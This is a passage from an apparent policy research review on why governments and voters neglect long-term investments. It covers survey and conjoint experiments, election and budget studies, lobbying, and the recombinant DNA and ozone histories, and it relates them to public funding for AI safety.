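The study measured distrust by asking respondents whether people in government waste a lot of tax money. Among those who thought so, moving the benefit from five to 40 years away reduced willingness to pay by 18 points on a 100-point scale. Among the others, the date had no detectable effect. If impatience were the main cause, the more trusting respondents should also have been less willing to pay for the distant benefit.

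That result is less solid than it looks. Trust in government, as measured by the full standard set of questions, had no influence on how people reacted to the date. Neither did views on whether officials are crooked or serve special interests. Views on waste had a clear influence only on answers about paying the reform's costs, and the 18-point figure leaves out respondents who had read that experts expected the plan to work. Researchers who try this many combinations will sometimes find a strong pattern by chance. Trust was also not randomly assigned, and people who trust the government with money may differ from other people in ways that the survey did not measure.

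The published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), added a second round of interviews and reached the same conclusion. It attributed much of the bias towards the present to uncertainty and found little evidence of impatience. It also ruled out that trusting people had skimmed the briefing and missed the date, since they spent as long reading it as everyone else. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) reports that support was nearly 20 percent higher with the five-year date than with the 40-year date. Assuring people that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" and easy to carry out made the date matter significantly less. This is better evidence than the link with trust, because Jacobs and Matthews assigned the assurance at random.

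### Who manages the money

*Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) also tested the role of distrust, by changing the institution in charge while keeping the policy the same. The online experiments used representative samples of American adults and a proposal to raise the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) reported that support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than when Congress would oversee them. Among conservatives, support doubled when local governments replaced Congress. Since the tax and the repairs were the same, the conservatives who changed their minds were objecting to Congress, not to public spending as such.

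Two further experiments compared rules for protecting the money. People were more willing to pay higher taxes if the revenue went into a separate fund for a single purpose. Such a fund is a commitment device, a legal or financial arrangement that makes it harder for later governments to abandon a plan. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure people. This is a problem for proposals to protect long-term policy by moving it out of politicians' reach, because an expert AI agency might make better decisions without gaining more public support for its budget. The legal minimum that Congress set for ethics research in the Human Genome Project is closer to the separate fund that people preferred.

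These experiments varied who would manage the money but not when the benefits would come. They therefore show that distrust lowers support for public investment in general, but not that the effect is largest when the benefits are far away. Surveys from other countries are consistent with a wider effect. Ogami lists several in which people with more trust in political institutions were more supportive of future generations or of spending on education, renewable energy and infrastructure. One study, covering Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China, found that trusting people were more willing to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of later generations.

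In the same study, people who expected living standards to keep rising were also more willing to make sacrifices. Economists usually argue the opposite, since a poorer generation has less reason to save for a richer one. If the survey is right, telling voters that AI will make their grandchildren rich won't necessarily weaken their support for spending on safety.

### A disagreement from Finland

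A Finnish experiment in Ogami's review casts doubt on the importance of trust. In February 2019, researchers showed about 830 adults seven pairs of imaginary policies and asked them to choose one from each pair. The policies differed at random in seven respects, including when the benefits would arrive, how certain they were, what the policy would cost and who would decide it. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters when people consider all of them together. Respondents also find it harder to give the respectable answer, because nobody asks them directly whether they care about the future.

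| Feature of the policy | Change in support, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Benefits after 5–10 years instead of 0–2 years | no detectable change |
| Benefits after 20–30 years instead of 0–2 years | −3.7 |
| A small tax increase instead of none | no detectable change |
| A significant tax increase instead of none | −19 |
| The European Union decides | −5.7 |
| Experts are in favour but politicians are sceptical | −6 |
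| Politicians are in favour but experts are sceptical | −6 |

Finnish voters were thus willing to wait well past the next election. Support for a policy fell when its benefits were 20 to 30 years away, but a large tax increase reduced support five times as much. The policy's subject also mattered more than when its benefits would arrive, with education about 23 points more popular than immigration.

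The Finnish researchers found no reliable difference in how much people with low and high trust in parliament, politicians and parties marked down distant benefits, although Jacobs and Matthews's work would suggest that distrustful people do so more. The test was not a strong one, since only 87 respondents were in the high-trust group. It also used general political trust, which had made no difference in the American study either. The Finnish survey did not measure the narrower belief about wasted taxes, which was the only one that had mattered there. The Finnish policies also came with a stated level of certainty, so respondents had less reason to judge that certainty from their own opinion of politicians.

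The two results are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, but the Finnish penalty for a wait of 20 to 30 years still needs an explanation. People may really be impatient, in which case a more trustworthy government could not remove the penalty. Or they may not have believed that a benefit three decades away was certain, even though they were told it was, just as many Americans disbelieved the 40-year date.

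Small costs and distant benefits may be a particularly unpopular combination. A small tax increase reduced support by about seven points when the benefits were 20 to 30 years away, but made almost no difference when they were closer. This was one of many combinations tested, and it only just reached statistical significance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

If these results carry over to AI, support for a policy will depend partly on when voters expect the danger to arrive. In the Finnish survey, a policy lost no support when the danger was five to ten years away, a range that includes many AI companies' forecasts. The expert panel's median of 2050 falls in or near the range where support dropped. Anthropic's survey found that voters also tend to expect slower progress than the people building the technology. The six-point drop in support when experts disagree may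 be a greater obstacle, because AI experts disagree in public and will probably continue to.

### Choosing between generations

*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) examined how people weigh benefits to later generations, rather than delayed benefits to themselves. It put questions to about 10,000 adults in face-to-face interviews for a British government survey between 2013 and 2015. Interviewers said the government was considering three health policies but the country could afford only one. Each policy would start the next year, last for 30 years and cost the same, but they divided six million saved lives differently between the respondent's own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Later rounds asked about preventing 600 disastrous floods instead.

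| Benefit to own, children's and grandchildren's generation (millions of lives or hundreds of floods) | Lives, first version | Lives, second version | Floods, first version | Floods, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 23% | 29% | 32% |
| 0, 3, 3 | 26% | 22% | 26% | 21% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 54% | not offered | 40% | not offered |
| 1, 2, 3 | not offered | 51% | not offered | 40% |

The remaining 5% to 8% had no preference. Someone who cared mainly about people now alive would have picked the policy in the top row, but at most a third of respondents did. Graham and her colleagues suspected that people had chosen the equal division because it looked fair, without thinking about the future. So in the second version they replaced it with a policy that favoured later generations, which was almost as popular. In every version, more than a fifth of respondents chose the policy that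 would do nothing for their own generation.

Older people were more likely to put their own generation first. People who had never had children were too, but only when the question was about lives. The flood questions were asked after the severe winter flooding of 2013–14, which may explain why more people wanted protection for themselves.

Earlier research had found the opposite. As Graham and colleagues recount, a typical respondent in an American study from 1994 considered one life saved today worth as much as six lives saved in 25 years, or 45 lives in 100 years. The implied discount rate is the yearly growth that turns one life into six over 25 years:

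6^(1/25) − 1 ≈ 7.4% a year.

The same calculation for the longer period gives 45^(1/100) − 1 ≈ 3.9% a year. The 7.4% rate is slightly above the highest official rate in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, so on this evidence American officials value the future about as little as the public does.

The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. The 1994 study's questions were about anonymous people at a distant date, whereas the British survey's referred to "your children's generation" and "your grandchildren's generation". In an American survey by Shane Frederick that also used generations, 80% of respondents preferred saving 100 lives in each of three generations to saving 300 in their own. A person can be impatient when asked about dates but generous when asked about grandchildren, so neither question alone reveals their true preference. A politician arguing for AI safety could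 describe the same policy in terms of dates or generations.

Respondents in the British survey could also be generous without giving up anything themselves. All three policies cost the same and saved the same number of lives, and the people who would lose out were as anonymous as those who would gain. In Germany, Marius Busemeyer studied how people weigh future generations against the urgent needs of people living now. The abstract of *Who cares for the future?* (2023) reports "significant, but not overwhelming support" for putting future generations first, while Ogami describes the same study as finding that a majority preferred to put present needs first. Both descriptions are consistent with a large minority favouring future generations.

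Support falls further when a policy takes money from something people already have. Ogami cites several European experiments in which spending on education was popular until respondents learned that cuts to pensions or unemployment benefits would pay for it. Someone who favours more AI safety research may likewise change their mind if the money would come from hospitals, and a poll that doesn't say where the money would come from cannot detect this.

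### Judging the future and judging the past

A 2023 study, which Ogami also reviews, compared how Americans value past and future events. The researchers asked three samples to evaluate national conditions such as job gains and losses, and chose at random whether to describe them as past or future. Respondents discounted future gains only modestly, and preferred to take losses immediately rather than later. They discounted past events more steeply than future events equally far from the present.

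Elections depend partly on how voters judge the past. A government that spends money to prevent a disaster may have the public's approval at the time but get little credit eight years later. Successful prevention makes this worse, because voters have no disaster to remember. A public that plans sensibly when asked about the future could therefore still give politicians poor incentives. This is an inference, because the study measured opinions about national conditions, not votes.

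Voters may also underestimate how much other voters care about future generations. Researchers writing in the Miami Herald surveyed 1,000 American adults in two groups. One group gave its own views about future generations, including how many generations society should consider when making decisions. The other guessed what the average American would answer. People cared substantially about future generations but underestimated how much others did. If politicians make the same mistake, they will expect more resistance to long-term policies than they would meet.

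### What politicians expect from voters

Experiments with politicians are rarer, and most involve local councillors, who are easier to recruit than ministers. Ogami summarises several without giving effect sizes. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2024) followed local politicians in Canada for three years and asked them to choose between infrastructure policies. Politicians were no more reluctant to invest when an election was near, and left-wing and right-wing politicians made similar choices. The size of the short-term costs did affect their choices, and politicians who thought that voters cared about the long term were more willing to invest in it.

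Politicians' beliefs about voters therefore matter even when they are false. A councillor who wrongly thinks voters are short-sighted has the same reason to avoid a long-term policy as one who is right about them. The correlation could also arise because politicians who dislike a policy find it convenient to believe that the public would never accept it.

Cronert and Nyman (2023) found that Swedish local politicians were less supportive of policy investments funded by higher taxes or spending cuts than of those funded by a budget surplus. Using the surplus meant giving up other uses for it, but nobody would face a higher tax bill or lose a service. Fear of voters does not fully explain the politicians' views, since many of them, with a close election in prospect, looked more favourably on increasing the share of the budget for investment than on reducing it.

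A related Swedish survey asked politicians whether long-term policies conflict with winning votes. Those who were more confident of keeping office at the next election saw less of a conflict, as did those who thought a later government was unlikely to reverse the policy. Politicians thus seem to share the worry that Jacobs and Matthews found among voters, that someone else will undo the plan before it pays off.

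Mullin and Hansen (2023) asked local politicians in the United States about raising a fee to pay for infrastructure improvements, after telling some of them that local news had reported on failing infrastructure. This information increased support for the fee, but only among politicians who had faced an opponent at their last election. The coverage gave them some assurance that voters would know why the money was needed, whereas politicians who had run unopposed had less need to worry about justifying a higher charge.

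Electoral competition therefore makes politicians wary of visible costs, but also responsive to problems that voters have heard about. This suggests that reports of actual AI failures may do more to win support for a safety budget than even well-founded forecasts. However, broken pipes and closed bridges are familiar, and voters can see when someone has repaired them. A councillor can be much less certain of getting credit for work on a danger that experts still argue about.

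### A game with later players

Survey respondents neither pay the taxes nor receive the benefits they are asked about, whereas players in a laboratory game decide what to do with real money, although the sums are small. In *Cooperating with the Future*, Hauser and colleagues (2014) designed a game in which one group decides what to leave for the next.

Each round works as follows:

1. Five players share a pool of 100 units, which are worth money. Each may take up to 20.
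2. If together they take 50 units or fewer, the pool refills and five new players face the same choice.
3. If they take more than 50, the pool is gone, and all later groups get nothing.

Each player has only one turn, so later players cannot reward restraint or punish greed, and a player who holds back gains nothing from it. An equal and sustainable share is 10 units each. If one player takes 20, the other four can save the pool only by taking no more than 7.5 each on average. If two players take 20, the other three can take only 10 units between them without depleting it.

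When players decided individually, the first group almost always destroyed the pool. Most players were willing to leave enough for their successors, but a minority took far more than their share and did most of the damage. Hauser and colleagues then let the players vote. Each proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, of the five proposals. Suppose the proposals are 8, 10, 10, 20 and 20. Without a vote, the players would take 68 units and ruin the pool, but with one, each gets 10, so they take 50 in total and the pool refills.

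Groups that voted sustained the pool consistently. Voting restrained the greedy minority and reassured players who were willing to hold back if others did too. It failed when the result bound only some players, because the rest could still take as much as they liked.

The game is evidence that democratic decisions are not inherently short-sighted. Players cared about the future more than their individual choices suggested, and this showed when they decided collectively. The failure of partial voting is more relevant to AI, because a country's voters can bind their own companies but not foreign ones.

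The rules also removed most of what makes AI hard to plan for. Players knew exactly how much they could safely take and that the pool would refill if they stayed within that limit. They did not have to judge whether the danger was real or whether a proposed remedy would work. The few units of money at stake were also much less tempting than the profits from a new technology, so a minority that behaved badly in the game might behave worse outside it.

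### From hypothetical choices to AI budgets

Survey experiments are good at showing whether a detail changes people's minds, but worse at predicting how many would support a real policy. Respondents consider a single proposal for a few minutes, with the costs and benefits set out clearly and nobody campaigning against it. Some also give the answer that makes them look good. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* describes this problem and also points out that the usual questions don't separate attitudes to time from attitudes to risk. Someone who prefers $100 today to $120 next year may be impatient, or may doubt that the $120 will come. The paper proposes a cheaper version of a laboratory method called convex time budgets, in which people divide a sum between an earlier and a later payment instead of choosing one.

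Questions about moral duty are even less like budget decisions, because a person can answer them sincerely and still vote against a tax. Law and Syropoulos (2025), for example, asked 3,876 Americans how many future generations individuals and governments should consider when they make collective decisions.

How much these attitudes matter for AI depends on how much AI policy costs voters. The US AI testing centre costs each American about three cents a year, and the withdrawn amendment would have raised this to 29 cents. No voter in any of these experiments faced a cost that small. In Finland, even a noticeable tax increase did not reduce support if it was slight and the benefits were not decades away. Public impatience is therefore a poor explanation for the centre's small budget. Neglect is more plausible, since voters who do not know the centre exists cannot reward politicians for funding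 it.

The $100 billion a year that Jones thought easy to justify comes to about $294 per American. That is almost as much as the yearly tax rise that Jacobs and Matthews presented as the consequence of doing nothing about Social Security. Most of their respondents rejected a smaller increase, even though it would have protected a pension that many of them expected to receive. A government asking for that much for AI safety would have to explain a less familiar danger and promise a less certain benefit.

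Voters also have more reasons to doubt spending on AI safety than spending on pensions. They may not believe that the danger is real, that researchers know how to reduce it, or that the government will keep funding the work. A dedicated fund would help with only the last of these doubts. Simple assurances worked in the Social Security experiment because the remedy was to save money, but nobody could honestly give the same assurance about controlling advanced AI.

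The most important gap is in evidence about how people actually vote. Ogami noted that most research on voters consists of survey experiments, and that it remained unclear whether voters reward politicians who make policy investments. Politicians have to guess, and the Canadian and Swedish studies suggest that their guesses affect what they are willing to do.

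## Statistical studies of elections, institutions and lobbying

Political short-termism is usually blamed on short electoral cycles. Election returns, budgets and lists of laws test this explanation more directly than surveys can, because they record what voters and governments did. If the explanation is right, long-term policy should stall as an election approaches, and countries that vote equally often should neglect the future to about the same degree. The evidence for the first prediction is mixed, and the second is false. How often a country votes seems to matter less than what voters notice, how easily a government could lose office and who bears the cost.

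### The political business cycle

In Nordhaus's 1975 model, a government cares only about re-election. Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, gives a simplified version with two periods, one just after an election and one just before the next. The government chooses the inflation rate in each. When inflation is higher than people expected, output rises and unemployment falls. Voters dislike both unemployment and inflation, assume that inflation will stay where it was, and have partly forgotten the first period by polling day. Setting two of the model's constants to 1 gives the changes in inflation that win the most votes:

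- after the election: *a* − *m*(2 + *ρ*)/2
- before the next election: *a* − *m*/2

Here *a* is the gap between the target for output and its normal level, *m* is how much voters dislike inflation compared with unemployment, and *ρ* is the rate at which they forget. If *a* and *m* are both 2 and *ρ* is 1, inflation falls by one point after the election, which causes a slump, and rises by one point before the next, which causes a boom. The faster voters forget, the deeper the slump a government can risk after an election.

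The slump lowers the inflation that people expect, so the later boom causes less inflation. Even this cynical government accepts early harm for a later gain, as long as the gain arrives before the vote. The model predicts worse results beyond that date. Nordhaus (1989) wrote that because voters judge governments by the past, the political system has a short time horizon and ends up with high inflation.

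Among early tests of the cycle, Dubois lists five sets of authors who found it in inflation or unemployment and six who did not. Economists also objected that a government cannot surprise people with inflation if they can foresee what it will do, so the cycle disappears. Later models therefore assumed that voters are rational but learn only after a delay how competent a government is. In these models, the government overspends before an election to look competent, so researchers began to look for the cycle in budgets.

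Statistical studies have found little manipulation of government budgets around elections. Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies and found that spending and debt rise around elections while revenue falls, but only by small amounts. Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, used 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little if any systematic evidence that leaders manipulate budgets to win. They found much clearer evidence that researchers had selectively reported results showing such manipulation. Klomp and de Haan (2013), in *Political budget cycles and election outcomes*, studied 65 democracies from 1975 to 2005 and found that elections hardly affected fiscal policy in most of them. In the exceptions, which included both young and established democracies, the extra spending won governments fairly few votes.

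### Climate laws in election years

A government could keep its total budget unchanged before an election and still postpone measures with distant benefits. Ogami's review includes several studies that looked for this in environmental policy. Fankhauser and colleagues found that democracies pass significantly fewer climate laws in election years. In data from 125 countries, Stef and Ashta found fewer new environmental laws and regulations in the year before legislative elections. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of renewable energy also grew more slowly in election years. But Garmann found no effect of election years on OECD countries' carbon dioxide emissions.

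The pattern was reversed in the US House of Representatives, where McAlexander and Urpelainen found that members of both parties were more likely to vote for environmental measures before an election. Candidates with large contributions from the oil and gas industry tended to oppose such measures at other times, but moved towards the public's view when they needed votes.

These studies measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. A count of laws can fall because legislators are away campaigning, even if they pass the same bills a year later. Emissions respond slowly to laws, so a study of emissions could miss a real election-year effect. The House votes come closest to measuring politicians' incentives. They suggest that an approaching election makes politicians follow the public more closely, which helps long-term policy where the public wants it and harms it elsewhere.

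Short-sightedness can also vary while the electoral calendar stays the same. *Context Matters*, a study of European Union decisions on climate targets and car emissions, reports that short-sightedness differed over time and between policy areas. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council also responded differently to voters and interest groups.

### Votes for disaster relief and for preparedness

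None of this establishes whether voters reward a government that invests. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) studies that question using data on American counties. It divides federal spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control, and compares both with the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. It controls for each county's lasting characteristics and for national conditions in each election year, so the results depend on how spending and votes changed within counties.

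The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year. The gap between the two kinds of spending widened over time. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent $5.00 per person on relief and $1.41 on preparedness. Before the 2004 election, the figures were $68.18 and $0.53, excluding grants to fire departments that mostly concerned terrorism.

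Voters rewarded relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, which works out at roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although it was a very good investment by Healy and Malhotra's estimate:

1. **The effect.** Spending 1% more on preparedness over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.
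2. **The saving.** Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so 0.105% of it is $49.4 million.
3. **The cost.** Preparedness averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
4. **The return in one cycle.** $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37 for each dollar.
5. **The return in all later cycles.** Flood defences go on working but wear out. With 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, the total is worth about $15 today.

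The $15 estimate is highly uncertain. The margin of error on the first step puts the one-cycle return between about $1.60 and $13, though even the lowest figure covers the cost. Healy and Malhotra also warned that their estimate is an average, so the next dollar may achieve less, as with Chevalier's calculation for asteroids.

Their tests of why voters ignored preparedness gave evidence against impatience as the explanation. About 45% of the preparedness money went to projects that began and ended within one presidential term. These projects reduced damage about as well as the rest and earned no more votes. Spending in the final year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting what had happened earlier. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris.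 Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would have rewarded preparedness spending paid that way.

Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, objected that we cannot infer what voters want from election results if voters have not heard what the government did. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, whereas few people read about a new flood wall. In their survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. The researchers also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

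Those answers are hypothetical, but results from real ballots are consistent with them. Gilens and colleagues found 11 measures on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters in a similar period. The sample is small, and legislatures may put forward only the measures they expect to pass. Still, the result is hard to explain if voters care only about relief.

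The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom notice it, which would leave politicians with little to gain from it. Legislators may make the problem worse by misjudging the public. A study that Gilens and colleagues cite found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

Disasters bring preparedness to public attention, but not for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to account for such a fall. A government may be able to draw attention to preparedness without a disaster. In the late 1990s, the federal programme Project Impact gave 57 communities preparedness grants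 and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share changed by 1.9 points more in their favour there than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treated this as only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

### Safe governments and shared power

A government can also invest without being rewarded by voters if they are unlikely to punish it. In his 2011 book, Jacobs compared pension reforms in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States and concluded that one of the conditions for a policy investment was electoral safety, meaning how confident an incumbent can be of keeping office at the next election. Comparing four countries closely can show how ministers reasoned, but not how large the effect of electoral safety is.

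Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, looked for the same effect in climate policy across high-income democracies. He measured policy by a "shadow" carbon price, the amount by which government policy raises the price of carbon-based energy above its undistorted market level. All these countries had learned of climate change by the mid-1980s and signed the same treaty by 1992, but their policies soon differed greatly.

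Finnegan argued that proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, makes governments electorally safer. A party that loses a small share of its votes loses few seats, whereas in single-member districts it can lose dozens of close contests at once. Proportional systems also tend to produce coalitions, so voters find it harder to decide whom to blame, and a party that loses votes may still return to government. As he expected, climate policy was stricter under more proportional electoral rules, both across countries and within countries over time. In a later study, he found that petrol taxes were higher where elections were less competitive.

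In these countries, consumers paid much more of the cost relative to industry. The governments that did most for the climate were also the ones that voters could least easily punish, and the same protection would help a government impose a useless cost. Finnegan assumed that voters strongly discount the future, which the experiments with voters support only weakly, but his argument would still hold if voters simply disliked higher prices.

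Electoral safety does not help every kind of investment. According to Ogami, Jacques studied party manifestos in OECD countries and found that parties wrote more about technology and infrastructure when they were more likely to enter office. They wrote most about education when competition was fiercest. In the US House of Representatives, Republicans who had won narrowly were more likely to support environmental measures at election time.

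Sharing power with opposition parties addresses a different fear, that the next government will cancel the plan. An opposition that had to agree to a policy has less reason to undo it later, and a governing party that will probably be in the next coalition can defend it from inside. Johannes Lindvall, whose work Ogami reviews, argued that this reassurance makes parties more willing to propose costly reforms. But every party able to protect an existing policy can also block a new one, a point that Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), in *Institutions and Climate Change*, make about veto powers in general. Shared power is therefore most useful to a country that already has a good policy.

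### Which industries resist, and which can be won over

Opposition comes from companies as well as voters. A carbon tax costs each household a little and a coal company a great deal, so the company has far more reason to fight it. Ogami lists the methods that utilities and fossil fuel firms have used to delay climate policy, including lobbying, testifying to committees, joining opposition coalitions and attacking climate science.

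However, businesses do not all want the same thing. In 2009 and 2010, American utilities with large amounts of renewable or gas-fired capacity lobbied for climate legislation because they expected to gain from it. Other firms support a policy to avoid a worse one. European power companies backed emissions trading because they thought a carbon tax would cost them more.

A firm may support a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a rule costs an efficient firm $5 million and its rival $20 million. The rival must raise its prices, and customers worth $8 million in profit move to the efficient firm, which ends up $3 million better off. Amanda Kennard found that American firms were likely to lobby for climate measures when they expected their competitors to bear higher costs. In Europe, an association of airlines with fuel-efficient fleets was more favourable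 to regulation than other airline groups. Such support can get a long-term policy passed, but the firm wants the version that hurts its rivals most, which may not be the one that prevents the most harm. A large AI company could have the same motive for backing safety rules that smaller laboratories cannot afford.

When a rule leaves an industry worse off, a government can negotiate compensation. Some countries routinely include employers and trade unions in making policy, which political scientists call concertation. Finnegan found stricter climate policy in these countries, and Ogami cites a similar result by Timo Seidl for spending on education, research and job training. Regular meetings give the government a place to negotiate and the industry some confidence that it will be paid. In Germany, a commission of interested groups agreed to end the use of coal by 2038 in return for large payments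 to the affected companies and regions.

Compensation can also work without negotiation. American legislators whose districts have many jobs in carbon-intensive industries usually vote against carbon taxes, but Daniel Kono found them more willing to vote for strict climate policies where unemployment benefits were generous. Campos and colleagues add that the prospect of payment can encourage an industry to hold out for more, which raises the cost of the change.

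Jacobs's pension cases also suggest that an interest group accepts a costly reform when it would gain in the long run and cannot push the cost onto somebody else. Groups whose rivals were too weak to resist preferred to make those rivals pay.

Governments have also tried to change what companies want by announcing policies far in advance. In 2017 France said it would ban petrol and diesel cars by 2040, which gave carmakers a reason to invest in electric ones. Such announcements work only if companies believe them. The European Commission has since reversed its own ban on combustion engines, as Campos and colleagues note, so companies have some reason to wait before acting on the next announcement.

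### What austerity cuts first

A policy investment that has survived elections and lobbying can still lose its funding when a government needs to reduce its deficit. In a 2021 study that Ogami also reviews, Jacques examined what OECD governments did in such periods. The share of spending on physical capital, which included infrastructure and research, fell. Spending on education, childcare and help for unemployed people to find work held up better. Jacques attributed this to governments under pressure protecting spending that soon benefits their constituents, such as nursery places.

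Seidl found that bad economic conditions also made it harder to invest in education and job training, so these are only relatively safe. AI safety research is in the vulnerable category because it is research, its benefits are uncertain, and no large group of voters would notice within a year if it stopped.

### Governments without competitive elections

If elections were the main obstacle to long-term policy, governments that do not face them should plan further ahead. China is the usual example. It works through five-year plans and has quickly built solar farms, wind farms and electric transport, while the United States withdrew from international climate agreements after the elections of 2016 and 2024. Campos and colleagues say this contrast leads some people to wonder whether democracies are at a disadvantage.

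The statistical comparisons offer that view little support. Fankhauser and colleagues found that democracies pass more climate laws on average than other countries, even though they pass fewer in election years. Another study that Campos and colleagues cite found slightly lower carbon emissions per unit of energy in countries with more civil liberties. Neither result is strong evidence that democracy causes foresight, because democracies are richer on average, and a government that rules by decree or plan may need fewer laws to achieve the same thing. But if elections were to blame, countries without them should have a clearer advantage, and many autocracies have no record comparable to China's.

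### From climate policy to a faster technology

Most of these findings are correlations among a few dozen countries that differ in many ways. Countries with proportional representation often also have organised bargaining with industry, and Finnegan argued that the two reinforce each other. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which one matters, or whether both result from something older, such as a habit of compromise. Countries also seldom change their electoral rules, so researchers can rarely compare the same country before and after a change.

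Reforms that many countries adopt at different times allow a better test. Campos and colleagues describe a study of 169 countries between 2000 and 2021, in which setting up a dedicated climate ministry reduced emissions by a total of 1.06 tonnes per person after five years. The reduction appeared only where governments could already carry out policy effectively. General measures of good government are much weaker predictors of emissions. In one study, improvements in these measures were associated with lower emissions in emerging economies and higher emissions in advanced ones, perhaps because a capable state is as able to build coal plants as to close them.

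These findings can't be applied directly to AI, because climate change develops over decades and AI may change greatly within a single term of office. The shorter timescale should help in one respect. If the danger and the benefit of preventing it both fall before the next election, a politician no longer has to pay for prevention that benefits a successor. But Healy and Malhotra found that voters overlooked one-term projects too, which suggests that this would not be enough.

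Safety rules for AI would also face different opponents. Most of their direct costs would fall on a small number of companies, so a government's ability to bargain with those companies may matter more than its electoral safety. But the arrangements that seem to help with climate policy, such as broad coalitions and negotiated compensation, take time. Germany's coal agreement gave the industry until 2038. If the leading AI companies' forecasts are right, a government that spent three years negotiating a similar settlement might finish after the systems it was meant to cover had been replaced.

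## Four histories of planning for a foreseen danger

Comparing dozens of countries can show which conditions accompany long-term policy, but not how a particular warning led, or failed to lead, to a plan. Four well-documented cases help show this. Biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and companies and public agencies repaired their computers before 2000. Britain spent more than a decade planning for a pandemic, then dropped the plan within weeks of needing it.

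### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, objected that the bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer could copy spliced genes in bacteria with a method simple enough for many laboratories to use.

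In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were judging a potential risk with few data. Researchers still appear to have kept to the pause.

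About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed to end the general pause and match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers who took federal money, though companies generally followed them. Congress debated several bills on the subject but passed none.

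The main drawbacks were the need for special laboratories and delays, which lasted years for some experiments. Meanwhile, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this work, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

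James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it as an overreaction. The historians Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, by contrast, criticised the meeting because its organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and had let scientists write the rules for their own work. The omission of weapons mattered because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to engineer pathogens. A voluntary pause could restrain only researchers who worked openly and cared what their colleagues thought.

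### The ozone layer

The warning about ozone also dates from 1974. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in Nature that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were too stable to break down near the ground. They would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

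Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy around 100,000 molecules of ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer. CFCs also last for decades, so the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

American shoppers began to avoid the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. Progress then slowed for several years. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on the chemicals. Two months later, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the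 British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% in a decade, a loss no model had predicted.

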